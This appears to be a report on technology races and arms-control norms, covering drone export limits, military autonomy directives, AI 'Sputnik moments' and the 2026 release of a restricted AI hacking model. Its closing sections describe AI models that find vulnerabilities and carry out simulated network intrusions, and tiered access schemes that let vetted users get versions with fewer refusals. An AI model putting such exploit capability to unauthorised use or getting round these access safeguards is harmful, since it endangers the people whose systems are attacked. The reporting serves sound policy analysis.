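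The export limits came from the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a voluntary arrangement dating from 1987 that now has 35 member states. Its strictest limits apply to "Category I" systems, which can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Members are supposed to apply a "strong presumption" of refusal to exports of these systems, as Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* explains. The regime was meant to limit the spread of missiles that could deliver weapons of mass destruction, but its definition also covers large drones such as the American Reaper. New Paradigms Forum's *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* calls the regime "gravely out of date" because many drones that meet the definition pose no such threat.

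### How other states got armed drones

At first, few countries had armed drones. Israel acquired them in 2004 and Britain in 2008, but by 2016 another fifteen countries had them.

*Who's prone to drone?* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022) uses a dataset its researchers built of the countries that pursued and obtained armed drones each year from 1994 to 2019. They found that security threats such as terrorism did not fully explain which countries did so. Whether a country was a democracy made no significant difference between 1994 and 2010. From 2011 to 2019, non-democracies became significantly more likely to obtain armed drones, which Horowitz and colleagues attribute to China's entry into the export market.

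The difference between the two kinds of government makes this explanation more convincing. If armed drones had spread only because they became better and cheaper, democracies should have acquired them at a similar rate. But several authoritarian governments also went to war in the second period, including in Yemen and Libya, so greater demand may explain part of the change. The data can't show what these governments would have done if China had refused to sell.

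China doesn't belong to the MTCR, so it had never agreed to refuse these sales by default. Israel doesn't belong either, and The Cipher Brief describes it as the largest exporter of drone technology, with 60% of the market. Turkey does belong, but its best-known armed drone, the Bayraktar TB2, carries only about 150 kilograms, so Turkey could sell it without breaching the Category I limit. Turkey's customers include countries in the Central Sahel, a conflict-prone region of Africa, according to Vision of Humanity's *How drones have shaped the nature of conflict*.

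Turkey had earlier tried and failed to buy armed drones from the United States. It was already developing its own drones, but the American refusal gave it another reason to invest in the industry, and it became a competing supplier.

Vision of Humanity also reports that the number of states using drones rose from 16 in 2018 to 40 in 2023. Over the same period, the number of non-state groups that had carried out at least one drone attack rose from six to 91. Some insurgents turn commercial drones into flying bombs, which are far too small for the MTCR's main limits to cover.

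### Why refusing to sell failed

When a supplier refuses to sell, the buyer loses the whole capability if there is no other supplier. Otherwise, it loses only the difference between that supplier's product and the next best one. Once China was selling armed drones, a country that the United States turned down might get a less capable aircraft but could still carry out strikes.

The United States also lost influence by refusing to sell drones. A government that sells a drone can attach conditions to its use and threaten to withhold spare parts if the buyer breaks those conditions. In the worked example from the section on technology races, an offer of access discouraged racing most when the rival would lose the offer by racing. A country that the United States had already refused had no such offer to lose by buying from China.

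In October 2016, the United States and more than 40 other countries issued a nonbinding joint declaration on armed drone exports. They agreed that international law applied to the use of these drones and that exporters should consider a buyer's past behavior. China and Israel did not join the declaration. CNAS (2017), an American think tank, recommended selling more armed drones to close partners that agreed to principles for their proper use.

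The United States began to loosen its export limits in several steps. Since 2017 it has asked its MTCR partners to relax the guidelines for some drones, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025). In 2020 it decided on its own to treat selected drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres per hour less strictly, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules*. The Biden administration announced a more flexible interpretation of its own in 2025.

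In September 2025 the Trump administration went further and began treating large military drones like fighter jets instead of missiles. Reuters' *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports* reports that this made it possible to sell more than 100 Reaper-type drones to Saudi Arabia. An official said the United States would become the leading supplier "instead of ceding that space to Turkey and China."

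A further rule, in force since 13 August 2026, eased controls on certain civilian, dual-use and military drones and their parts. According to Steptoe's *Critical updates to certain US export controls for UAVs*, one aim was to reflect that some of the controlled items were now available worldwide. The United States had hoped other exporters would adopt its restraint, but it moved closer to their less restrictive practice instead.

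Defenders of the limits can reply that the limits still delayed the spread of armed drones. In *Proliferated Drones*, CNAS called the spread of drones inevitable but thought the United States could slow it. Few countries had armed drones before 2011, which fits this view, although large drones also need airfields, trained crews and satellite links, which would have held many countries back anyway. The Gulf states are better evidence, because they wanted American drones and had the money for them. Reuters names the United Arab Emirates among the countries that struggled to acquire the best American models. American refusals probably delayed these buyers until China offered an alternative, but by 2020 the Emirates and Saudi Arabia had both carried out deadly drone attacks in Libya and Yemen.

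A delay is more valuable if the first mover uses it to secure agreement on rules. The United States proposed common export principles only in 2016, when its competitors were already established and had little reason to accept them. The MTCR may also have been more useful against missiles than against drones. The Congressional Research Service reports that many observers consider the regime's standards effective and want to keep them. If the United States can reinterpret the rules to help its drone makers, other members can reinterpret them to help their own exports.

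### Did other states copy the American justification?

911 Legacies' *The Evolution of Armed Drones for Targeted Killing after 9/11* argues that the United States opened Pandora's box by using armed drones for targeted killing. Other states later used armed drones too, but this doesn't show that they accepted the United States' legal argument.

Many of their strikes were at home, against armed groups, so these governments didn't have to claim a right of self-defence in another country. Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2020), in *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global*, mention Turkey's strikes on Kurdish militants inside Turkey, Nigeria's on Boko Haram and Iraq's on Islamic State.

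Britain came closer to copying the American position. In August 2015 it used a drone to kill Reyaad Khan, a British member of Islamic State, in Syria, where British forces had not yet joined the air campaign. Britain told the UN Security Council that it had acted in self-defence. A few weeks earlier, Turkey had told the Council that Syria was neither able nor willing to stop threats from its territory, which is almost exactly the American argument. But Turkey was justifying air strikes in general, so the argument could spread independently of drones, which had already spread without it.

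The reasons that states give are therefore better evidence than their strikes. The UN Charter requires governments to report acts of self-defence to the Security Council, and these letters show whether they rely on the American doctrine. Governments also reveal their position by accepting or rejecting the doctrine when another state uses it against a friendly country. Silence is harder to interpret because, as with Sputnik, a government may tolerate one flight or strike without agreeing to a general rule.

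Israel was killing suspected militants with helicopters before September 2001, and the United States objected at the time, so Israel can't have learned the practice from American drone strikes. Other states may have copied the strikes because they seemed to work. Schwartz, Fuhrmann and Horowitz found in *Do Armed Drones Counter Terrorism, Or Are They Counterproductive?* that armed drone programmes in eighteen countries were associated with significant reductions in terrorism between 2001 and 2019. A government that wanted the same result would not have needed an American precedent. The practice spread widely, but clear endorsements of the doctrine came mostly from a smaller group that included American allies.

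### Directive 3000.09

The United States also wrote early rules for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. The Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive requires these weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

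The directive requires less than many people assume. An article in War on the Rocks points out that it doesn't prohibit any type of autonomous weapon. A commander can exercise the required human judgment before launch, when deciding to send a weapon into an area, and nobody has to approve each target. The directive also excludes mines, unarmed vehicles and autonomous cyber capabilities, such as software that breaks into computers.

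Its main safeguards are testing and, for certain weapons, a review by senior officials. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need". Earlier Pentagon statements had implied that no weapon had gone through the review. Breaking Defense (2023) reasoned that, if so, either no programme had required the review or any that did had received a waiver. Congress has since required the Pentagon to report each waiver within 30 days.

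*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Noah Tan, 2026) discusses weapons that can operate autonomously but that the military fields as semi-autonomous, meaning that a person selects the targets. A small change in settings or software could turn one kind of weapon into the other, so an outsider who inspected the weapon would have trouble telling which rule applied.

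Even close allies haven't adopted the American wording on human control. The Cove, an Australian Army website, reports that Australia's coalition partners use three different formulas.

### The Political Declaration

In February 2023, at a summit in The Hague, the United States tried to turn its approach into an international norm. It proposed the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* and invited all states to join. The declaration, as published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls for military AI to comply with international law and to operate within a responsible human chain of command. It is not a treaty, and it does not define which weapons are unacceptable.

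*U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries* (Vergun) reports that 47 states had endorsed the declaration by November 2023. Others joined in 2024. The endorsers include many American allies, but China and Russia have stayed out, and Israel and Ukraine were missing from the first list. DailyAI's *31 Countries endorse US guardrails for military use of AI* suggests that China and Russia objected more to the declaration's American origin than to its content, and that Israel and Ukraine held back because they were using AI in their own wars. These explanations are guesses, but China wasn't refusing every international statement about AI, since it signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety that same month.

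Rivals had little reason to sign the declaration. Freedom of space had offered the Soviet Union a right it wanted to use, whereas China could develop military AI whether or not it endorsed the American principles. Signing would have brought it no technology and no verified limit on American weapons. CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) described the declaration as a blueprint for a growing consensus, but that consensus was mainly among countries the United States didn't expect to fight.

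### Ukraine and the pressure to automate

Meanwhile, the war in Ukraine gave armies a practical reason to automate. Small attack drones usually depend on a radio link to a pilot, and both sides learned to jam it. One answer was software that recognises or tracks a target, so the drone can fly the last part of its route without the pilot. Ukraine and Russia both adopted this kind of guidance without waiting for governments to agree on rules.

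Much of the drone autonomy used in Ukraine would be legal under the American directive. If a pilot chooses a vehicle and the software only keeps the drone on course towards it, the weapon is semi-autonomous. The use of such drones in Ukraine therefore doesn't prove that either side rejected human control over targets. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026) cautions that public information doesn't always show how far humans were involved in a particular attack.

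Both armies could see the advantage of a drone that jamming couldn't stop without an American example. If only one side automated its drones, the other would be at a disadvantage because it would keep losing drones to jamming. This resembles the prisoner's dilemma, and a non-binding declaration doesn't change either side's incentive to automate.

### Late 2026

In September 2026 the US Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for Autonomous Warfare Command. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* reports his view that the war in Ukraine had shown the need for a system built to adapt quickly. The Pentagon aims to establish the command by October 2027. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes the deadlines the project's leaders have since set for the preparations.

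In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine to envisage systems in which AI starts an action and a human monitors it. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* quotes the document's warning that the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human was always in the loop for critical operational decisions, which is a stronger assurance than Directive 3000.09 provides.

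On 5 June President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. His order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), accuses competitors of using autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". It still requires AI systems to be controllable and commanders to be accountable, but also calls for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. It doesn't mention the Political Declaration.

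Senator Ruben Gallego objected in a letter a week later that a rushed update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. Gallego (2026) added that the United States could lose its bases in allied countries after such an incident, which would give adversaries a reason to trick hastily fielded weapons into causing one. The deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version by the start of December. A Senate bill would write some of the directive's testing requirements into law.

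The Pentagon is already struggling to apply its existing safeguards. In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said that their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects are too few to represent the whole department, and some were at an early stage. But in February the office that helps to teach these principles had filled only three of its ten authorised posts.

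International talks on autonomous weapons have moved slowly. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch blames years of stalemate largely on states that used the consensus rule to block progress. In November 2026 the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on autonomous weapons. According to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), 163 states had called for negotiations on such an instrument the month before, but the conference left open whether it would be legally binding.

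## AlphaGo, ChatGPT and DeepSeek: public displays of AI capability

Armed drones took more than a decade to spread widely. Commentators have claimed much faster effects for three public displays of AI: AlphaGo's victories at the board game Go in 2016 and 2017, the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. They called each one a "Sputnik moment", meaning it shocked a rival into racing.

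When a government says an event made it act, the event may be the cause or an excuse for something the government already wanted to do. As in the earlier cases, plans dated before the event and spending after it help to tell which. So does knowing who gained from pointing to a rival. A ministry that wants a larger budget or a company that wants lighter regulation has a reason to exaggerate the shock, though it may still be telling the truth.

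### AlphaGo and China's plan of 2017

Go has more possible positions than there are atoms in the known universe, so a computer can't win by examining them all. AlphaGo, built by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, learned from human games and from playing against itself. In March 2016 it beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie of China, the world's best player, in all three games. That July, China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

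Kai-Fu Lee, who runs a venture capital fund in Beijing, makes the best-known case for a connection. In an excerpt from his book *AI Superpowers* (2018), he writes that more than 280 million people in China watched the games against Lee Sedol and that the country caught an "artificial intelligence fever" overnight. He adds that the national plan appeared less than two months after Ke Jie's defeat. A paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, which draws on his book, calls the Lee Sedol match a jolt as dramatic as Sputnik.

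Two professors who had advised the government also told the New York Times that the Go defeats contributed to the plan's ambitions, according to Quartz's *China got a wake-up call on AI*. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) reports that they called AlphaGo's mastery of Go a "Sputnik moment" that made officials immediately reconsider their AI strategy. Their testimony deserves some weight, but much of the popular story rests on these two unnamed advisers and one investor.

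The dates of Chinese policy documents are more informative.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2015 | The State Council's "Internet Plus" plan includes a section on AI |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol |
| May 2016 | A three-year AI plan sets targets for 2018 |
| July 2016 | The government announces 15 scientific "megaprojects", without one for AI |
| September 2016 | The Chinese Academy of Engineering meets to plan an AI strategy to 2030 |
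| February 2017 | AI becomes the sixteenth megaproject |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie |
| July 2017 | The State Council publishes the national AI plan |

The Chinese government was interested in AI before either match. DigiChina's *State Council Guiding Opinions Concerning Vigorously Moving Forward the “Internet Plus” Plan* (2015) shows that the government already wanted computing clusters for very large-scale deep learning, the method behind AlphaGo, and Chinese companies that would lead the world in AI. The three-year plan came out two months after Lee Sedol's defeat, but its stated purpose was to carry out the 2015 document, and CSET's translation, *“Internet+” Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, doesn't mention AlphaGo.

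Ke Jie's defeat came too late to have prompted the national plan. Fudan University's *Dean Feng was elected as the expert of the compilation group* (2016) records that, almost nine months before the match, the science ministry had already commissioned the Academy to draw up a strategy for leadership in AI by 2030, the same goal and date as in the final plan. The interval of less than two months between the match and the plan, which Lee emphasises, is therefore very weak evidence that the match influenced the plan.

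Lee Sedol's defeat is harder to dismiss as a cause, because the Chinese government made AI a megaproject within a year of it. That status brought substantial funding, according to Ding. But the government had left AI off its list of megaprojects four months after the match, which doesn't fit the professors' account of an immediate change of mind.

Other events could also explain the change. The American government published an AI research strategy in October 2016, and Ding finds evidence that China used American strategy as a reference point. China's State Council opens its 2017 plan, *新一代人工智能发展规划*, by noting that the major developed countries were treating AI as vital to competitiveness and security and were rushing out their own policies. Pan's *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (2016) argued for a Chinese programme and mentioned AlphaGo, but gave more space to domestic needs,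 such as those of the more than 330 Chinese cities trying to use information technology to run their services.

Private investment in Chinese AI was also rising before the national plan. *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (Triolo and Goodrich, 2018) observes that China's technology giants had invested heavily in AI well before the government set targets. Ding cites figures showing that more Chinese AI companies were founded from 2014 to 2016, and more money was invested in them, than in all earlier years combined. Lee says that Chinese investors responded to the plan by providing 48% of the world's venture funding for AI in 2017, but the plan came out in the second half of that year, so it can't explain all of that funding.

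Several people and institutions gained from the new priority. *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017) attributes the plan to a science ministry that was losing influence and hoped AI would keep it relevant. The ministry got a new office to promote the plan. Pan became head of the plan's 27-member advisory committee in November 2017, according to CSET's *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee*. Lee's fund was likely to benefit from enthusiasm about Chinese AI.

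However, the government doesn't seem to have used Ke Jie's match to rally the public. Axios' *Sunday's technology stories* (2017) notes that the government blocked live coverage. Lee Sedol's defeat most plausibly helped AI advance within a planning process that had already begun. AlphaGo may have affected China's AI effort much as HMS Dreadnought affected German shipbuilding, by speeding up work that would have gone ahead anyway. The case isn't evidence about whether rivals accept rules set by whoever deploys first, since DeepMind proposed none.

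### ChatGPT and Google

On 30 November 2022, OpenAI, an American AI company, released its chatbot ChatGPT to the public on the web. Google already had most of what it needed to compete. In 2017 its researchers had published the transformer, the design ChatGPT is based on, and in 2021 it had announced a conversational model called LaMDA. It had been reluctant to offer LaMDA to the public, partly because a chatbot that stated falsehoods could damage the company's reputation.

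In December 2022 Google's management declared a "code red" and moved staff to AI products. The company announced a chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, a day before Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology. Google's advertisement for Bard included a false claim about the James Webb Space Telescope, and its parent company's market value fell by about $100 billion in a day. Google still opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain in March. In April it announced that it would merge its two main AI laboratories.

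Google's response is much stronger evidence of counter-racing than anything that followed AlphaGo. Google had the technology and a settled policy of caution, and it dropped the policy within weeks. It also accepted OpenAI's deployment norm that the public could use an experimental chatbot despite its errors. A rival that accepts a first mover's permissive norm becomes less careful.

### ChatGPT and Beijing

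Chinese companies hurried too. Baidu, which runs the country's largest search engine, presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023. By the end of May, state research institutes had counted 79 large language models from Chinese organisations. That count included models from as early as 2020, before ChatGPT, so it can't measure the reaction to ChatGPT on its own.

The Chinese government was more worried about what chatbots would tell people. In April 2023 it published draft rules for AI that generates text, images or other content, requiring all training data to comply with the state's information controls and reflect "core socialist values". According to The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules*, this would have set companies back by months, because they rely on foreign websites that contain censored material. The final version in July focused on what the models produced. That month,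 Sheehan's *China’s AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023) described Beijing as leading the way in AI regulation.

Even the softer rules caused delays. In an interview in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Matt Sheehan recalls that companies held back models for three to six months in 2023 while regulators wrote the rules and worked through the first approvals. These approvals were essentially licences, though they have since become more like registration. Baidu's experience fits his account, as it opened Ernie Bot to the general public only at the end of August, more than five months after presenting it.

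Companies still have to run and submit many tests before a release, mostly about political and social content. Kevin Xu, another guest in the interview, points out that China began regulating AI-generated content in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT existed. So the government responded to ChatGPT partly by extending controls it was already building. It rejected OpenAI's practice of releasing a chatbot without official permission, while Chinese companies tried to copy the chatbot.

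### DeepSeek reverses the roles

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in many steps before answering. OpenAI had introduced the first prominent reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. R1 was similarly capable, but DeepSeek gave its weights away, so American companies that charged for access to their models had to respond.

*The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) argues that OpenAI helped its competitors by proving that reasoning models worked. Once o1 was public, others could aim at "a confirmed target", and DeepSeek matched o1 four months later. The proof was probably useful, but DeepSeek can't have started from nothing when o1 came out in September. In December, *Is China Waking Up to the Dangers of AI* (The Diplomat, 2024) reported that a DeepSeek model had already beaten an early version of o1 on a test.

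That report also means Americans who followed the field had some warning, but the reaction in January was still dramatic. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". On 27 January the chip maker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then, and President Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, praised the model and promised to bring some releases forward. Meta reportedly set up "war rooms" of engineers to work out how DeepSeek had done it.

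Many of the supposed responses were already planned:

- OpenAI released its next reasoning model, o3-mini, on 31 January, but had announced it in December.
- Microsoft had said on 3 January that it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centres that financial year.
- OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in data centres, one day after R1 came out. Nobody arranges an investment of that size overnight.
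- Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI safety on the day of R1's release, as his party had promised in 2024.
- The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title, but Trump had ordered officials to write a plan on 23 January, before the market fell.

Calls for a race were also older. In 2024, a congressional advisory commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025, *Against racing to AGI*).

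Investors feared that DeepSeek's cheaper methods would reduce the need for data centres. Bloom (2025), in *DeepSeek*, reported a prediction that R1 would begin a "slow unwinding of the AI bet" in the West. In April, Meta instead raised its 2025 capital spending forecast from $60–65 billion to $64–72 billion. This shows that R1 didn't discourage investment. Whether it encouraged any is harder to say, because spending had already been rising steeply.

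R1 had a clearer effect on how American companies released their models. Altman said at the end of January that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models, and in August 2025 the company released its first open-weight language models since 2019. OpenAI kept its most capable models closed, so it adopted DeepSeek's practice only in part. DeepSeek was also not the only cause of the shift, since Meta had been publishing weights for years and DeepSeek had built smaller versions of R1 on Meta's Llama models.

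### Does talk of a race create one?

Some researchers worry less about the releases than about how people describe them. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that describing AI development as a race could make conflict more likely and encourage developers to neglect safety, even if no race had begun. Paul Scharre argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that military competition in AI wasn't an arms race, but that believing it was one could lead militaries to cut corners on testing and field unsafe systems.

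Arbel and Tokson argue that such talk can itself produce a security dilemma, as each country treats the other's investment as proof that the race is real.

Plenty of evidence shows that people find race rhetoric useful. Technology lobbyists cited China when they supported a ten-year moratorium on AI regulation by American states, and OpenAI has argued that restricting the use of copyrighted material would hurt the United States in its competition with China. These examples show who benefits from the rhetoric, but not that it changed a decision. Defense Secretary Hegseth provided somewhat better evidence of that when he ordered the military to adopt AI in a range of systems. He said it had to accept imperfectly aligned AI because moving too slowly was the greater risk, but he might have given the same order for other reasons.

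One reply is that the competition is real whether or not anyone calls it a race. China's 2017 plan aimed for a "first-mover advantage" in AI, years before American politicians made a race with China central to their AI policy. Google could see that ChatGPT threatened its search business without the race metaphor. If a rival is certain to race, avoiding the word won't slow it down. Supporters of racing tend to see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma.

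Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute that a race is inevitable. They define racing to AGI narrowly, as acting primarily to get there first, and don't think the United States and China were doing this in 2025. They also argue that a country can influence whether its rival races, so assuming a race is inevitable means missing the chance to prevent it. By their definition, a country can compete hard without racing. China's 2017 AI plan is an example. Creemers describes it as an attempt to deal with domestic problems, such as low productivity and the healthcare costs of an ageing population, and Ding also considers economic benefit the main motive.

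The competition was real, but it didn't force either government to put speed ahead of everything else. Race rhetoric probably does the most harm when officials have to choose between speed and other goals, such as when they decide how much testing a system needs.

### Why companies and governments react differently

A company that falls behind can lose customers within months, and its managers can change a product policy in days. Governments have more goals to balance and often want some control over the technology their companies are hurrying to build. OpenAI didn't offer ChatGPT in China, so the Chinese government could delay domestic chatbots without losing the home market to an American one.

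In the Carnegie Endowment paper *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) argue that the balance between control and growth shifts with China's view of its own technological and economic position. They describe a crackdown on technology companies from 2020 to late 2022, then looser restrictions until early 2025 to revive growth. The delays of 2023 therefore happened while policy was generally being relaxed. DeepSeek's success then made Beijing more confident about its technology while the economy remained weak. They say that these two influences had not moved in opposite directions since 2017, and that this split makes Chinese policy harder to predict.

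If they are right, an American release that makes China feel behind could lead Beijing to loosen its rules, and a Chinese success could lead it to tighten them. Chinese companies would have reason to keep competing either way.

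## Claude Mythos Preview: how American rivals and Washington responded

On 7 April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown flaws in software and write exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break in. Anthropic kept the model from the public and gave it to chosen organisations that build or protect important software. It also proposed limits on who should use such systems, which the developers of AlphaGo, ChatGPT and DeepSeek-R1 had not done when their systems surprised rivals. Other American developers could then decide whether to restrict the release of their own models in the same way, and the American government could decide whether to step in.

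### What Anthropic offered, and to whom

Anthropic named the programme Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, the launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft and Google. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits for the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The model's listed price was $25 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $125 per million output tokens.

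The argument for restricting the model was that defenders could use it to repair their software before attackers had anything similar. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, Anthropic predicted that many developers would soon have models this capable, and said that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent their misuse. On 2 June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 organisations in over 15 countries, including providers of power, water and healthcare. By then it expected many other companies to catch up within six to twelve months.

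The partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws in the first weeks. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems and rated 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Anthropic model. All these figures come from Anthropic or its partners, who had an interest in presenting the programme as a success.

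### How far ahead was Mythos?

The best independent measurements come from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that has run the same kinds of hacking test on AI models since 2023. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. The model solved 73% of the institute's expert-level "capture-the-flag" challenges, which require breaking into a system to retrieve hidden text. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. However, The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* notes that the simulated network had no active defenders or security monitoring.

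OpenAI released GPT-5.5 a little over two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, and by mid-May the institute had tested both. In February it had estimated that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that both models "substantially exceeded" that pace. Anthropic was still ahead. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version of Mythos completed the network attack in six of ten attempts, outperforming GPT-5.5, and completed a second simulation that no model had solved before.

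OpenAI therefore came close to Mythos within weeks, whereas Germany took nearly three years to put its first dreadnought into service. But OpenAI's speed isn't evidence of counter-racing, because a company can't plan and train a leading model in two weeks. GPT-5.5 must have been well under way before 7 April. OpenAI's hacking scores were also already rising steeply. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that on capture-the-flag tests, its best-known model of August 2025 scored 27% and a November model scored 76%.

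### OpenAI's version of the rule

OpenAI had been restricting cyber capabilities for two months when Anthropic announced Mythos. On 5 February it released GPT-5.3-Codex, which Sam Altman called the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity on its internal risk scale, according to Fortune (2026). The same day, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) set out a scheme that based access on identity. Ordinary users would get the model with safeguards that blocked suspicious requests. Security professionals could verify their identity to get fewer refusals, and some teams could ask to join an invite-only programme with more permissive models. OpenAI explained that the wording of a request does not reliably show its purpose, since "find vulnerabilities in my code" might come from a programmer or an attacker.

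On 14 April, a week after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI widened the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained to refuse fewer security requests, for vetted users only. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that it isn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". The programmer Willison (2026) noted that the announcement never mentioned Anthropic, though the quoted line reads like a criticism of Glasswing. He also noted that anyone who wanted OpenAI's best security tools still had to submit an extra application.

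In May OpenAI gave defenders of critical infrastructure a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the company's three levels of access with a request to write an exploit for a published flaw. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused, the version for verified defenders wrote the exploit, and only GPT-5.5-Cyber would also try it on a live server. OpenAI intended the Cyber model to refuse fewer requests than GPT-5.5, not to be much more capable.

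OpenAI soon grouped these models and its security products under the name Daybreak. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* describes Daybreak as a direct challenge to Mythos, and as more open than Mythos but still restricted in who could use it.

The limits tightened as the models improved. In August OpenAI delayed its next flagship, Astra, because the model had shown critical hacking abilities in safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Days later, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced a cyber version of an older model, GPT-5.6, and two tiers of approval, Blue and Red. Blue covers everyday defensive work such as reviewing code and analysing malware. Red covers authorised attacks on a customer's own systems and is open only to organisations. The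 table shows OpenAI's rules at the end of November.

| Model | Ordinary users | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation also has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
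| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

A self-employed security researcher can therefore get a more permissive version of GPT-6 Sol but not of GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI now pursues its ideal of access for every legitimate defender only with its less capable models.

### Who accepted whose rule?

OpenAI agreed with Anthropic that only vetted users should have a model's full hacking abilities, but not that the public should go without the model altogether. In April it judged that existing safeguards were good enough to release its current models broadly, and probably the next ones too, and it released GPT-5.5 to everyone on that basis.

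Anthropic soon did much the same. On 9 June it released a new model in two versions. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners, and Claude Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards, went to the public. Only a week earlier, Anthropic had written that it had yet to develop the safeguards needed for general release. It says it had doubled the staff working on the problem over the previous month, and that its own teams, the American government, the AI Security Institute and private organisations had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards. That may be enough to explain the change, but Anthropic is asking for a lot of trust by declaring its safety requirement met so soon after announcing it.

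The two companies have released their models in nearly the same way since then. By mid-November, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* invited security teams to apply for access through a verification programme, much as OpenAI had done since February. The price had fallen to about a third of what Anthropic first charged for Mythos Preview. OpenAI adopted Anthropic's practice of keeping its most permissive models for a small vetted group, and Anthropic adopted OpenAI's practice of selling the general model to everyone with the dangerous functions blocked.

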